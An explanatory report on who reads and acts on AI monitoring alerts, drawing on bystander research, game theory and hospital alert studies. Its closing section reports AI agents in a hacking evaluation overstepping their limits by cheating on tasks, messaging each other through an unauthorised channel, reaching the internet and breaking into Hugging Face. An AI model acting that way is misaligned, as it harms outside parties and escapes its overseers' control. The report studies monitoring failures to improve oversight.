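# Who Is Responsible for Reading and Acting on AI Monitoring Output

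## What is monitoring output, and who could be reading it?

Companies that deploy AI systems usually run other software to check on them. Monitoring output is what this software produces for somebody to read, such as flags on suspicious conversations, log entries, dashboard figures, and monthly reports. Most of it needs no response. An alert is monitoring output that requires a decision by a person or an automated process.

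A company that builds, runs and monitors its own software only has to look internally for whoever should read the monitoring output. AI systems often reach the public through several companies, and more than one of them may receive the sign that something has gone wrong, so it can be unclear which has to read it and which has to act on it. Part of the difficulty is psychological, since people tend to do less when others could also act (diffusion of responsibility). But part of it arises earlier, from how the work is divided between companies.

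### A bank and its suppliers

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a retail bank puts a customer-service assistant in its app. The assistant answers questions about accounts and fees and can do a few tasks, such as ordering a replacement card or opening a payment dispute. The developer is the company that trained the underlying language model. The bank reaches the model through a host platform, a cloud company that runs it for customers. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own product. It also pays a monitoring vendor, whose tool scores a copy of each conversation and posts the results to a dashboard. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the bank's controls exist and work, and reports its findings to the board.

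A survey of how British financial firms use AI, published in October 2026 by their regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives some idea of how common such dependence is. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated as highly material. For systems they had built themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems they had bought. Most of the detail comes from 105 full responses, as The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, so the numbers describe only the firms that answered. Still, a bank that relies on a bought system will often need somebody else to explain what a signal means.

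The signals themselves are a mixed lot. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories. Their report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. The other categories are security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on society. Here is one plausible way for the bank's signals to fall:

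| Signal | Category | Who receives it first | Who else may hold it, or part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse flag: someone tries to coax out another customer's details | Security | Host platform | Developer, bank |
| Error measure: share of answers about fees that are wrong | Functionality | Monitoring vendor | Bank |
| Drift measure: questions or answers moving away from what the bank tested | Functionality | Monitoring vendor | Bank |
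| Outage or slow replies | Operational | Host platform | Bank |
| Customer complaint | Human factors | Bank's call centre | Monitoring vendor, if the bank forwards it |
| Record of the assistant's actions: cards ordered, disputes opened | Compliance | Bank | Auditor, months later |

The table has no row for large-scale impacts because nobody in this arrangement measures them. What each company can technically see depends on the contracts and hosting arrangements.

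Automated flags also come from several kinds of monitor. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes fast classifiers that screen prompts and answers during a conversation, slower ones that re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and monitors that periodically review pooled logs. One bad conversation could therefore produce several pieces of monitoring output, hours or days apart, for different readers.

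No company in the chain has all the information. Sidhu and colleagues, writing about signals of harm in general, find them scattered across cloud providers, developers and the applications built on top. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can see little, which lies not far past the firms it has contracts with. Knowledge is divided too. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur, and users know best what they will use it for, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users may never hear of limitations that someone further up the chain has already identified. In the bank's case, an alert about wrong answers on overdrafts requires both the bank staff's knowledge of the overdraft rules and the developer staff's knowledge of how the model tends to fail.

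### Five steps from signal to effect

Suppose the developer updates the model, and the assistant starts wrongly telling customers that an overdraft fee no longer applies. The alert has to pass through five steps before the error is corrected.

1. Raised. The monitoring vendor's tool compares the assistant's answers with the bank's list of fees, and the share of wrong answers crosses a threshold.
2. Delivered. The host platform's notification service carries the alert to a shared inbox.
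3. Read. An outside support firm staffs that inbox overnight, and one of its analysts opens the message.
4. Decided. The analyst has no authority to withdraw part of the assistant. A manager at the bank does.
5. Acted on. The bank can block questions about overdrafts, but only the developer can repair the model.

That makes five steps and five organisations, and any one step can fail even if the other four work. The vendor may have set the threshold too high. The inbox may belong to a team the bank has dissolved. The analyst may read the message but mistake it for a test. If each step works 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, all five work about 77% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because the same tired team may handle two of them, so this figure is only a rough guide.

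The closest real counterpart comes from a single company, Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines the company's records of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. Microsoft divides the handling of an incident into detection, triage (finding the team that should deal with it), diagnosis and mitigation. For example, one of its monitors raises a high-severity incident when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past 60 minutes.

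Customers and engineers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to how new the services were, with nearly half still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of software. The monitors for generative AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Many incidents had to be moved from one team to another, and the generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control (an average of 1.12 units of time, compared with 0.65; Microsoft does not disclose the real durations).

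These records are nearly three years old, and most of the serious incidents in them were slowdowns and failed deployments. Wrong or unusable answers accounted for 14.5%. So the percentages may not apply to a bank's assistant today, but the trouble with triage probably does. Microsoft's engineers work for one employer and share one incident system, and they still had to pass incidents between teams to find the right one. At the bank, incidents have to pass between companies, under contracts that may not cover this. The high share of human reports suggests that the call centre could well know about the overdraft answers before the vendor's dashboard shows anything.

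### Doing the task, answering for it, being liable for it

Being responsible for an alert can mean at least three things. The first is reading it, which at night is the job of the support firm's analyst. The second is answering for whether it gets read. If an alert sits unopened for a week, the bank's head of digital services has to explain this to the board and change the rota. The third is being legally liable if customers lose money, and that may fall to the bank itself, whatever its suppliers did or failed to do.

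The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, distinguishes accountability, liability and responsibility slightly differently in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*. Accountability is an expectation, ethical or otherwise, that guides conduct and lets people explain the reasons for what they did. After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to get a better one in future. Liability refers to adverse legal consequences. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, in legal or non-legal settings. This sense of responsibility can cover the developer, whose update broke the overdraft answers, even though nobody there agreed to read the bank's inbox.

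The bank can pay the support firm to read alerts, but the bank is still responsible for what the AI agent does. Britain's competition authority updated its guidance on customer-facing AI agents in October 2026, and The Legal 500 summarises it as saying that a business keeps this responsibility when it uses a third-party supplier.

The reverse arrangement is worse, and it is easy to create by accident. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several chatbots give therapy at once, and one human therapist is on call to take over whenever an output matches a list of red flags. The therapist is responsible when something goes wrong but has little real power over what happens. The night analyst, who can open the bank's alerts but cannot switch anything off, is in much the same position.

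There are decent reasons to hold more than one company accountable. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives the main ones: developers make the early decisions and know things about the model that others don't, while deployers choose the context, which shapes its actual effects. NTIA also wanted developers to tell deployers the intended uses, and deployers to report back what happened. But sharing accountability can leave no single actor identifiably answerable. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), this can happen even within one organisation when accountability is spread over many roles and levels.

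### Monitoring and audit

A participant at a NIST workshop asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two as an open question. Their definition of monitoring covers any type of measurement, "potentially" continuous, which is broad enough to include an annual test. A sharper distinction helps the bank, with monitoring defined as continuous checking of the assistant and an audit as a periodic review of the bank's controls, including its monitoring.

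If the auditor visits every March, an alert that arrives in April and goes unread will be eleven months old by the next visit, too late to help a customer who has been paying the wrong fee since spring. The auditor can, however, count the past year's alerts, pick fifty, and ask what happened to each one. That would expose a pattern of unread alerts that people working through the inbox day by day might miss. The bank still needs someone to read the alerts as they arrive.

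Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that accountability should rely less on static audits and more on continuous monitoring of outcomes, because many failures appear only in use. British financial firms seem to put more effort into oversight before launch than after it. Lewis Silkin reports that human approval, review before deployment and vendor checks were widespread in the regulators' survey, while ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common.

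### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the fullest record so far of how people in the field see these questions. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues give the total attendance as over 250, but their figures for the separate workshops (33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 people at a larger meeting of NIST's AI Consortium) add up to 216. The large meeting drew people from most of the positions in the bank example. About 24 attendees came from compute providers and hosting platforms, 42 from deployers and distribution platforms, 39 from third-party evaluators, and 84 from academia. Many counted themselves in more than one group.

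The report's open questions include who is responsible for monitoring and who is responsible for remediating incidents. One participant asked who could act if monitoring turned anything up. Another found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Someone else asked when a company should report a finding up the supply chain and when it should report down. Many of these questions concern what happens after a monitor has raised an alert.

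These are practitioners' views, not measurements. NIST's staff took notes but made no recordings, so the quotations are near-verbatim at best, and all are anonymous. Two of the workshops were by invitation. Rao and colleagues counted how many remarks fell under each category of monitoring, but not how many attendees shared a particular worry. The report is good evidence that people who do this work consider the matter unsettled, but it can't be used to estimate how often alerts go unread.

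A year later, in July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues listed how to share monitoring responsibility between different actors as an open problem. They found that regulations and standards typically give the main responsibility to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy an AI system. For the bank's assistant, at least two companies fit that description.

Some evidence also comes from the FCA, a regulator, which published observations in October 2026 from its supervisory and other work with the industry. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises them. Some firms had deployed AI tools before they settled who would govern them, and when risks emerged there was no clear route for escalation (passing the problem to someone with the authority to deal with it). "Some firms" is not a rate either, but the observation describes something that happened. At the bank, the same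 problem would leave the night analyst able to open and understand the alert about overdraft fees, but with nobody to send it to.

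## Why do alerts go unanswered when several parties can see them?

When several people could deal with an alert, it can go unanswered because each leaves it to the others. This is called diffusion of responsibility, and it is nearly the opposite of what happened at the bank, where the night analyst had nobody to send the overdraft alert to. The idea is almost sixty years old, and people often state it more strongly than the evidence allows. Experiments have repeatedly found that each person does less when others could act, but the problem does not always go unsolved as a result.

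### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, though later researchers have questioned this account. The reports led the psychologists Darley and Latané to stage an emergency, which they described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They told students that they would be discussing the problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom to other participants, whose voices were recordings. One of these voices mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he stammered, begged for help, choked and went silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing.

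The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and get help. They mainly varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

| Other listeners | Students tested | Went for help before the voice fell silent | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, everyone who believed they were the only listener reported the seizure within the six minutes allowed, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear it. Nobody who had not reported it within three minutes did so later. The students who didn't report it did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still deciding whether to help, rather than having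 decided against it.

Darley and Latané had expected this result for three reasons. Listeners share the responsibility for acting, they share any blame for failing to act, and when they can't observe each other, each can assume that someone is already helping. The last reason applies directly to the bank, where the monitoring vendor's staff can't see whether anyone there has opened the dashboard.

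Students in the larger groups told the experimenters that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did, although the helping rates suggest that it had. Employees who are asked whether they left an alert to a colleague may therefore answer honestly but incorrectly.

The victim needs only one person to help. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the rates from the table, this is 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. Each listener was less likely to help when there were more of them, which almost exactly cancelled the benefit of the larger group. Darley and Latané did a similar calculation and found that having more listeners mainly delayed help. By 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, while a group of five would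 not yet have produced anyone. All these figures are rough because two of the conditions had only 13 students each.

### Fights on camera

*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined surveillance footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander intervened to calm the situation, for example by blocking contact or pulling an aggressor away. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by 1.1.

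This does not refute the seizure experiment, because Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether a person is less likely to help in company than alone. About a quarter of the bystanders acted, and perhaps more would have if each had been alone. The footage does suggest that a large enough crowd can make up for the reluctance of its members. However, the footage comes from city-centre nightlife districts, and the study counted even a calming gesture as helping.

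People in a street can also see the danger and whether anyone else has moved, and both seem to matter. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect did not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make a person more likely to step in. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025) reviews camera studies in which bystanders calmed violence more successfully when there were more of them and they coordinated. An alert about overdraft fees looks much like the other forty messages in the inbox, and its recipients sit in different buildings, so their position is closer to that of the students on the intercom.

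Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, uses economics to argue that whether a group or a single person is more likely to act depends on how many people would act if they were alone. A single person is more likely to act if most would, because members of a group leave the job to each other, but if few would, a group is more likely to contain somebody willing. This rule reconciles much of the evidence. In 80 earlier bystander studies, the victim was more likely to get help from one person in 32 and from a group in 48. The two were about equally likely to help where a lone bystander helped roughly 80% of the time.

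Campos-Mercade also tested the rule in a laboratory, where participants could pay €3 so that a stranger received €5. He formed one pool mostly of people who had already chosen to pay when deciding alone, and another mostly of people who had refused. The stranger was more likely to get the money from one person than from a group of two or three in the willing pool, but less likely in the unwilling pool.

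A good analyst working alone would presumably deal with well over 80% of alerts. The 80% figure comes from strangers helping strangers, so it may not apply to paid staff. But if a similar figure does, competent teams are the most likely to do worse when a second recipient is added.

### When a second watcher makes things worse

Suppose one watcher misses 10% of problems. If a second, equally good watcher works independently, both miss the same problem 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which is the usual argument for having two. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which is worse than the 10% that one attentive watcher would have missed.

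Two watchers break even with one when each catches about 68% of cases, since both would then miss roughly 10% (0.32 × 0.32). Each can slacken a good deal before the company would have been better off with one. In the seizure experiment, the response rate fell from 85% to 62% when students believed one other person was listening, just above the break-even point of 61% for a starting rate of 85%.

The 1% figure is too low even when nobody relaxes, because two people's misses are rarely independent. Both will miss an alert with a misleading title, for example. If half of each watcher's misses are alerts that nobody would have recognised, two fully attentive watchers still miss a little over 5%.

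### The volunteer's dilemma

Even a conscientious person may relax when others can see the same alert, partly because doing so can be rational. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which a single volunteer secures a benefit for everybody, and linked it to Darley and Latané's work.

Suppose n people receive an alert. If at least one of them acts, all of them get a benefit b, because customers stop getting wrong answers and nobody has to explain a failure to the board. Each person who acts also bears a burden c, which is smaller than b. This might be an hour's work or the embarrassment of waking an engineer over a false alarm.

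A person who acts gets b − c for certain, while a person who waits gets b if anyone else acts and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability that any one person fails to act. The other n − 1 people all fail to act with probability q^(n−1), so waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

If everyone were sure to act, each would do better to wait. If everyone were sure to wait, each would do better to act. When all of them behave alike, the only stable arrangement is one in which acting and waiting are worth the same:

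b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that none of the n people acts is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit, c/b is 0.1 and the results are as follows.

| People who receive the alert | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
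| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards c/b, which is 10% here. If the burden of acting is half the benefit, so that c/b is 50%, the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two people and 42% with five.

The result depends on many assumptions. Everyone stands to gain and lose the same amounts, and knows this. One person's action is enough. Each person decides once, at the same time as the others and without seeing or talking to them, and nobody enjoys being the one who acts. The model also assumes that everyone follows the same strategy. Without this assumption, the game has other stable outcomes, in which one particular person always answers the alert and the rest leave it to her. Naming an owner is an attempt to reach one of these outcomes.

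*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) describes a version of the game in which players can see whether anyone has acted yet. Each player decides how long to wait in the hope that someone else will act first, while the delay harms them all. A shared ticket that shows whether anyone has picked up the alert might therefore turn some missed alerts into late ones.

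Laboratory tests support only half of the model. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But it also became rarer for nobody to volunteer as groups grew, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Campos-Mercade (2020) found a similar result in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, using a game in which a victim loses money until somebody pays to stop the loss. People in larger groups waited longer and helped less, but victims got help sooner and more often. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* also reports that each person gave less often when others could give, while the recipient was better off.

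The likely reason is that people differ. About 30% of Campos-Mercade's participants never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people. Other people want to do the job themselves. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo told groups that one member had missed out on a $10 bonus and that any other member could give up a small sum to put this right. When helping cost $1 and the donor got public credit, 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, even though somebody else might have done it. When it cost $4 and the donor stayed anonymous, 15% did.

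A group can count on having such a person only if it is large. If 15% of people are like this, a random group of twenty has a 96% chance of including at least one, but a group of five has only a 56% chance. The bank's overdraft alert goes to perhaps four or five people. Dealing with an alert at three in the morning is also more like the costly, anonymous version of the experiment.

### Critical scans at a veterans' hospital

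None of these experiments involved alerts or people whose job was to read them. Research on medical alerts comes closer. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked the critical imaging alerts that outpatient clinicians received at a US veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics between November 2007 and June 2008. Of 123,638 scans and X-rays, 1,196 were abnormal enough for a radiologist to send an alert. Each alert appeared in a window whenever the clinician logged on, until somebody opened it or two weeks passed. The researchers checked the patients' records for signs of a response and, if they found none, usually telephoned the clinician.

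After four weeks, 92 of the alerts (7.7%) had led to no follow-up. Most of these concerned a suspected new cancer. Over the following months, 26 of the 92 patients received a new diagnosis, and 11 of those 26 had cancer.

Clinicians left 217 alerts (18.1%) unopened, but opening an alert made little difference to follow-up. Follow-up was missing for 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Some clinicians learned of the result without opening the alert, for instance from a radiologist's phone call or while reading the patient's record for another reason, which narrows the gap between the two rates. Somebody had opened the alert in 71 of the 92 cases without follow-up, and the hospital's software recorded all 71 as acknowledged.

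About half of the alerts went to two clinicians. Singh and colleagues counted an alert as opened or followed up if either clinician had done so, which should have given alerts with two recipients a clear advantage over alerts with one.

| | Sent to one clinician | Sent to two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 589 | 607 |
| Unopened after two weeks | 12% | 24% |
| No follow-up after four weeks | 6.6% | 8.7% |

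If two clinicians had each followed up as reliably as a single clinician did, and independently of the other, they would have missed about 0.4% of cases. They actually missed 8.7%, the rate expected if each independently followed up only about 70% of the time.

The unadjusted difference in follow-up between alerts with one recipient and alerts with two is small and could be chance (p = 0.17). After the researchers adjusted for the type of clinician, the specialty, the kind of scan, hospital admissions and phone calls from the radiologist, the odds of missing follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). The true effect could be anything from negligible to very large. Singh and colleagues suggest that the patient's regular doctor and the clinician who ordered the scan may each assume the other is dealing with it. Seven of the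 clinicians they telephoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible. The researchers had not set out to ask about this, so seven may be an undercount.

This finding doesn't prove diffusion of responsibility, because the hospital did not choose at random which alerts went to two people. Its software sent a second alert to the patient's regular doctor when a trainee, a specialist or a substitute had ordered the scan. In those cases, the person who ordered the scan was less likely to know the patient or to be around when the result arrived. Trainees spent half a day to a day in the clinic every two weeks, and 49% of the alerts on scans they had ordered went unopened, compared with 14% for fully qualified physicians.

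The statistical adjustment covers trainee status and specialty, but not whether the clinician was a substitute or how well they knew the patient. The software was also meant to send a second alert whenever a trainee ordered a scan, so there were probably few trainee cases with a single alert to use for comparison. The study is good evidence that adding a second recipient did not help nearly as much as independent checking would, but it is much less certain whether the second recipient made things worse.

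Follow-up was missing in 1.5% of cases where a radiologist had also spoken to a clinician by phone, compared with 11.3% of cases with the electronic alert alone (excluding patients later admitted to hospital). But radiologists phoned about the most urgent findings, which clinicians would probably have dealt with faster anyway.

### Too many alerts

Overload is the most obvious rival explanation, and it has good support. Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, held focus groups with 44 staff at two large veterans' facilities. Participants mentioned the number of alerts more often than any other barrier. One clinician described receiving 60 to 70 a day and spending two or three minutes on each, a total of two to three and a half hours. Another had counted 150 on an ordinary day.

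Overload is partly a result of having several recipients, though. One of the clinicians complained that "everybody expects us to be the backup", and thought the workload would fall by half if other departments handled their own alerts. Every precautionary copy adds to someone's queue and makes them more likely to miss something that only they would have caught. These are the impressions of a few dozen people, but the mechanism is convincing. If the bank copies its monitoring vendor, its host platform and two internal teams on every drift warning, four or five inboxes will be busier, and the warnings may get no more attention.

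In *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020) analysed 88 internal investigations of delayed diagnoses in the US veterans' health system, all involving information technology. In 34, staff received a notification but did not act on it. Overload was a factor in 20 investigations, a lack of cover for absent staff in 18 and unclear responsibility in 11. In one case, a primary care doctor and a specialist both received the biopsy results, and neither took the appropriate action.

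These numbers are not failure rates, because one investigation can count under several causes and all 88 began with a known delay. They show overload nearly twice as often as unclear responsibility, but they may undercount unclear responsibility. Investigators can find an inbox with 200 notifications, but a doctor's half-conscious assumption that a colleague is handling the alert leaves no trace. Even the doctor may not be aware of it, as the students in the seizure experiment did not recognise the effect in themselves.

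### No authority, or not enough information

A recipient may also do nothing because they lack the power to act. This explains little of the Houston result, since clinicians there could order the follow-up tests themselves. It probably matters more for AI systems that several companies supply. *No One to Blame* calls a position like the night analyst's "nominal responsibility". In the literature and interviews coded for the paper, only six passages discussed it, compared with 48 about accountability gaps between organisations. Those counts reflect what writers and interviewees chose to discuss, so they can't establish which problem is more common.

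Missing information can have the same effect. In 14 of the investigations that Powell and colleagues reviewed, the necessary information was hard to find, and in 15 staff had trouble obtaining or viewing outside records. The problem seems likely to be worse in AI supply chains, since firms in them often document little about who relies on whom, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). An engineer at the developer who doesn't know the bank's fees may reasonably leave the overdraft alert to the bank, provided somebody there is looking at it.

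A company could find out which of these problems it has by changing one thing at a time. If the cause is diffusion of responsibility, sending the same alert to fewer people should improve the response. If the cause is overload, cutting the total number of alerts should help, however many people receive each one. Neither change would do much for a night analyst who can't switch anything off, or for an engineer who doesn't know the fees. None of the medical studies ran such a comparison, which is largely why their results are hard to interpret.

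### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980, in writing about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. The problem, which the bank's arrangement also raised, is that it is hard to decide who is accountable for an outcome when many people contributed to it. It arises after the event, whereas diffusion of responsibility concerns what people do beforehand. An organisation could have either problem without the other. For example, five engineers might all respond promptly to an alert, but it might still be unclear who caused the fault.

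In AI supply chains, the problem extends across companies. A machine learning engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* compared AI developers to an aircraft maker that blames a supplier, because they too can say they were just using somebody else's component. Hopkins and colleagues argue that these chains developed without an overall design, and that the resulting assumption of minimal responsibility benefits the more powerful firms.

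Many hands can nonetheless make diffusion of responsibility worse, because people who expect to escape blame later have less reason to act now. The volunteer's dilemma gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the only benefit of acting is avoiding blame, which all the recipients of an alert would share equally, and the effort of acting is a tenth as bad as taking the full blame. With five recipients, the effort is half as bad as each person's share of the blame, and the chance that nobody acts is 42%, compared with 5.6% if each of the five faced the full blame. With ten recipients, each person's share of the blame is no worse than the effort of acting, so none of them has a selfish reason to respond.

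## Where did the response fail in recent AI incidents?

In most of the Houston cases without follow-up, somebody had opened the alert. Staff had also seen the warning signs in two recent incidents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In one, they investigated a warning about a test of hacking skills but let the test continue. Two weeks later, AI systems taking the same test broke into another company. In the other, staff read a user's violent conversations and banned the account but didn't call the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people. The five steps from the bank example (raised, delivered, read, decided, acted on) help locate the failure in each incident.

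### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran copies of the models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task step by step. The agents were not supposed to have contact with each other or the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

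Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages through a shared software service, got onto the internet, and eventually entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though some refused.

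This timeline mostly follows OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI's incident responders |
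| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Both companies know of the intrusion, but not that OpenAI's agents caused it |
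| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation | OpenAI knows that agents have attacked its own systems |
| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

### The alert of 27 June

The first three steps worked on 27 June. A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network, and responders investigated. They traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

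OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticised this gap two days after the technical report came out, writing in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report has essentially no employee reasoning in it. One plausible explanation is that the test asked agents to hack, so the responders more or less expected to see activity that looked like hacking. If so, they had an innocent explanation ready for an accurate alert.

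It is also unclear who could have halted the run. OpenAI's word "advised" suggests that the decision belonged to somebody else, but the company does not name a person or a role. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", presumably because the existing rules had not been clear enough.

Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the break-in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from experiments that OpenAI launched after it approved a restart on 7 July. A halt in June would have helped only if it had led someone to find out what the agents were doing and change the test's conditions before resuming it. The decision to restart may therefore have mattered more than the decision not to stop. OpenAI has not said who made either decision.

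### The repair of 5 July

Before the restart, OpenAI had a second chance to notice the problem. The agents' activity overloaded the shared service late on 4 July, and an alert followed the next day. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and started a rebuilt version. On 6 July OpenAI told the service's manufacturer about the flaw.

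This response repaired the broken service quickly and fairly thoroughly, but it did not deal with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and by just after midnight UTC the agents had reached the internet again by another route.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But an internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May, and the responders of 27 June had described it. The failure was in passing this information to the leaders, within a single company and with no supplier or contract involved. Microsoft's engineers had similar trouble.

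The delay may also have made the agents more dangerous, since an earlier response might have changed their training as well as the test. OpenAI trained the research model that led the attack while agents had the message board and improvised internet access. The company later found that sharing information through unauthorised channels had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to this model.

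None of this establishes diffusion of responsibility. The May team may have assumed that security staff already knew, reported the matter to someone who did nothing, or thought the behaviour was a curiosity. These explanations would need different remedies, and choosing between them would require the staff's own accounts. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because their study did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes. Almost everything known about the human response comes from OpenAI itself.

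### Which monitors were off

For the test, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this in its first statement, on 21 July. The agents also ran without the instructions that steer OpenAI's public products and without its "auto-review" system, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen.

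OpenAI had not extended chain-of-thought monitoring to these evaluations, although it already used it on much of its internal coding and on many training runs. This monitoring checks the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. Unlike blocking a model's actions, reading its reasoning would not have spoiled the measurement, so the purpose of the test doesn't explain why this monitoring was missing.

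Ordinary security monitoring stayed on and produced the June and July alerts. But OpenAI reports no alert of its own between 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. During those days the response failed at the first step, because no monitor raised an alert for anyone at OpenAI to act on.

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after adjusting its monitoring techniques to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. An earlier page would also have helped only if its recipients had stopped the run, which the recipients of the 27 June alert did not do.

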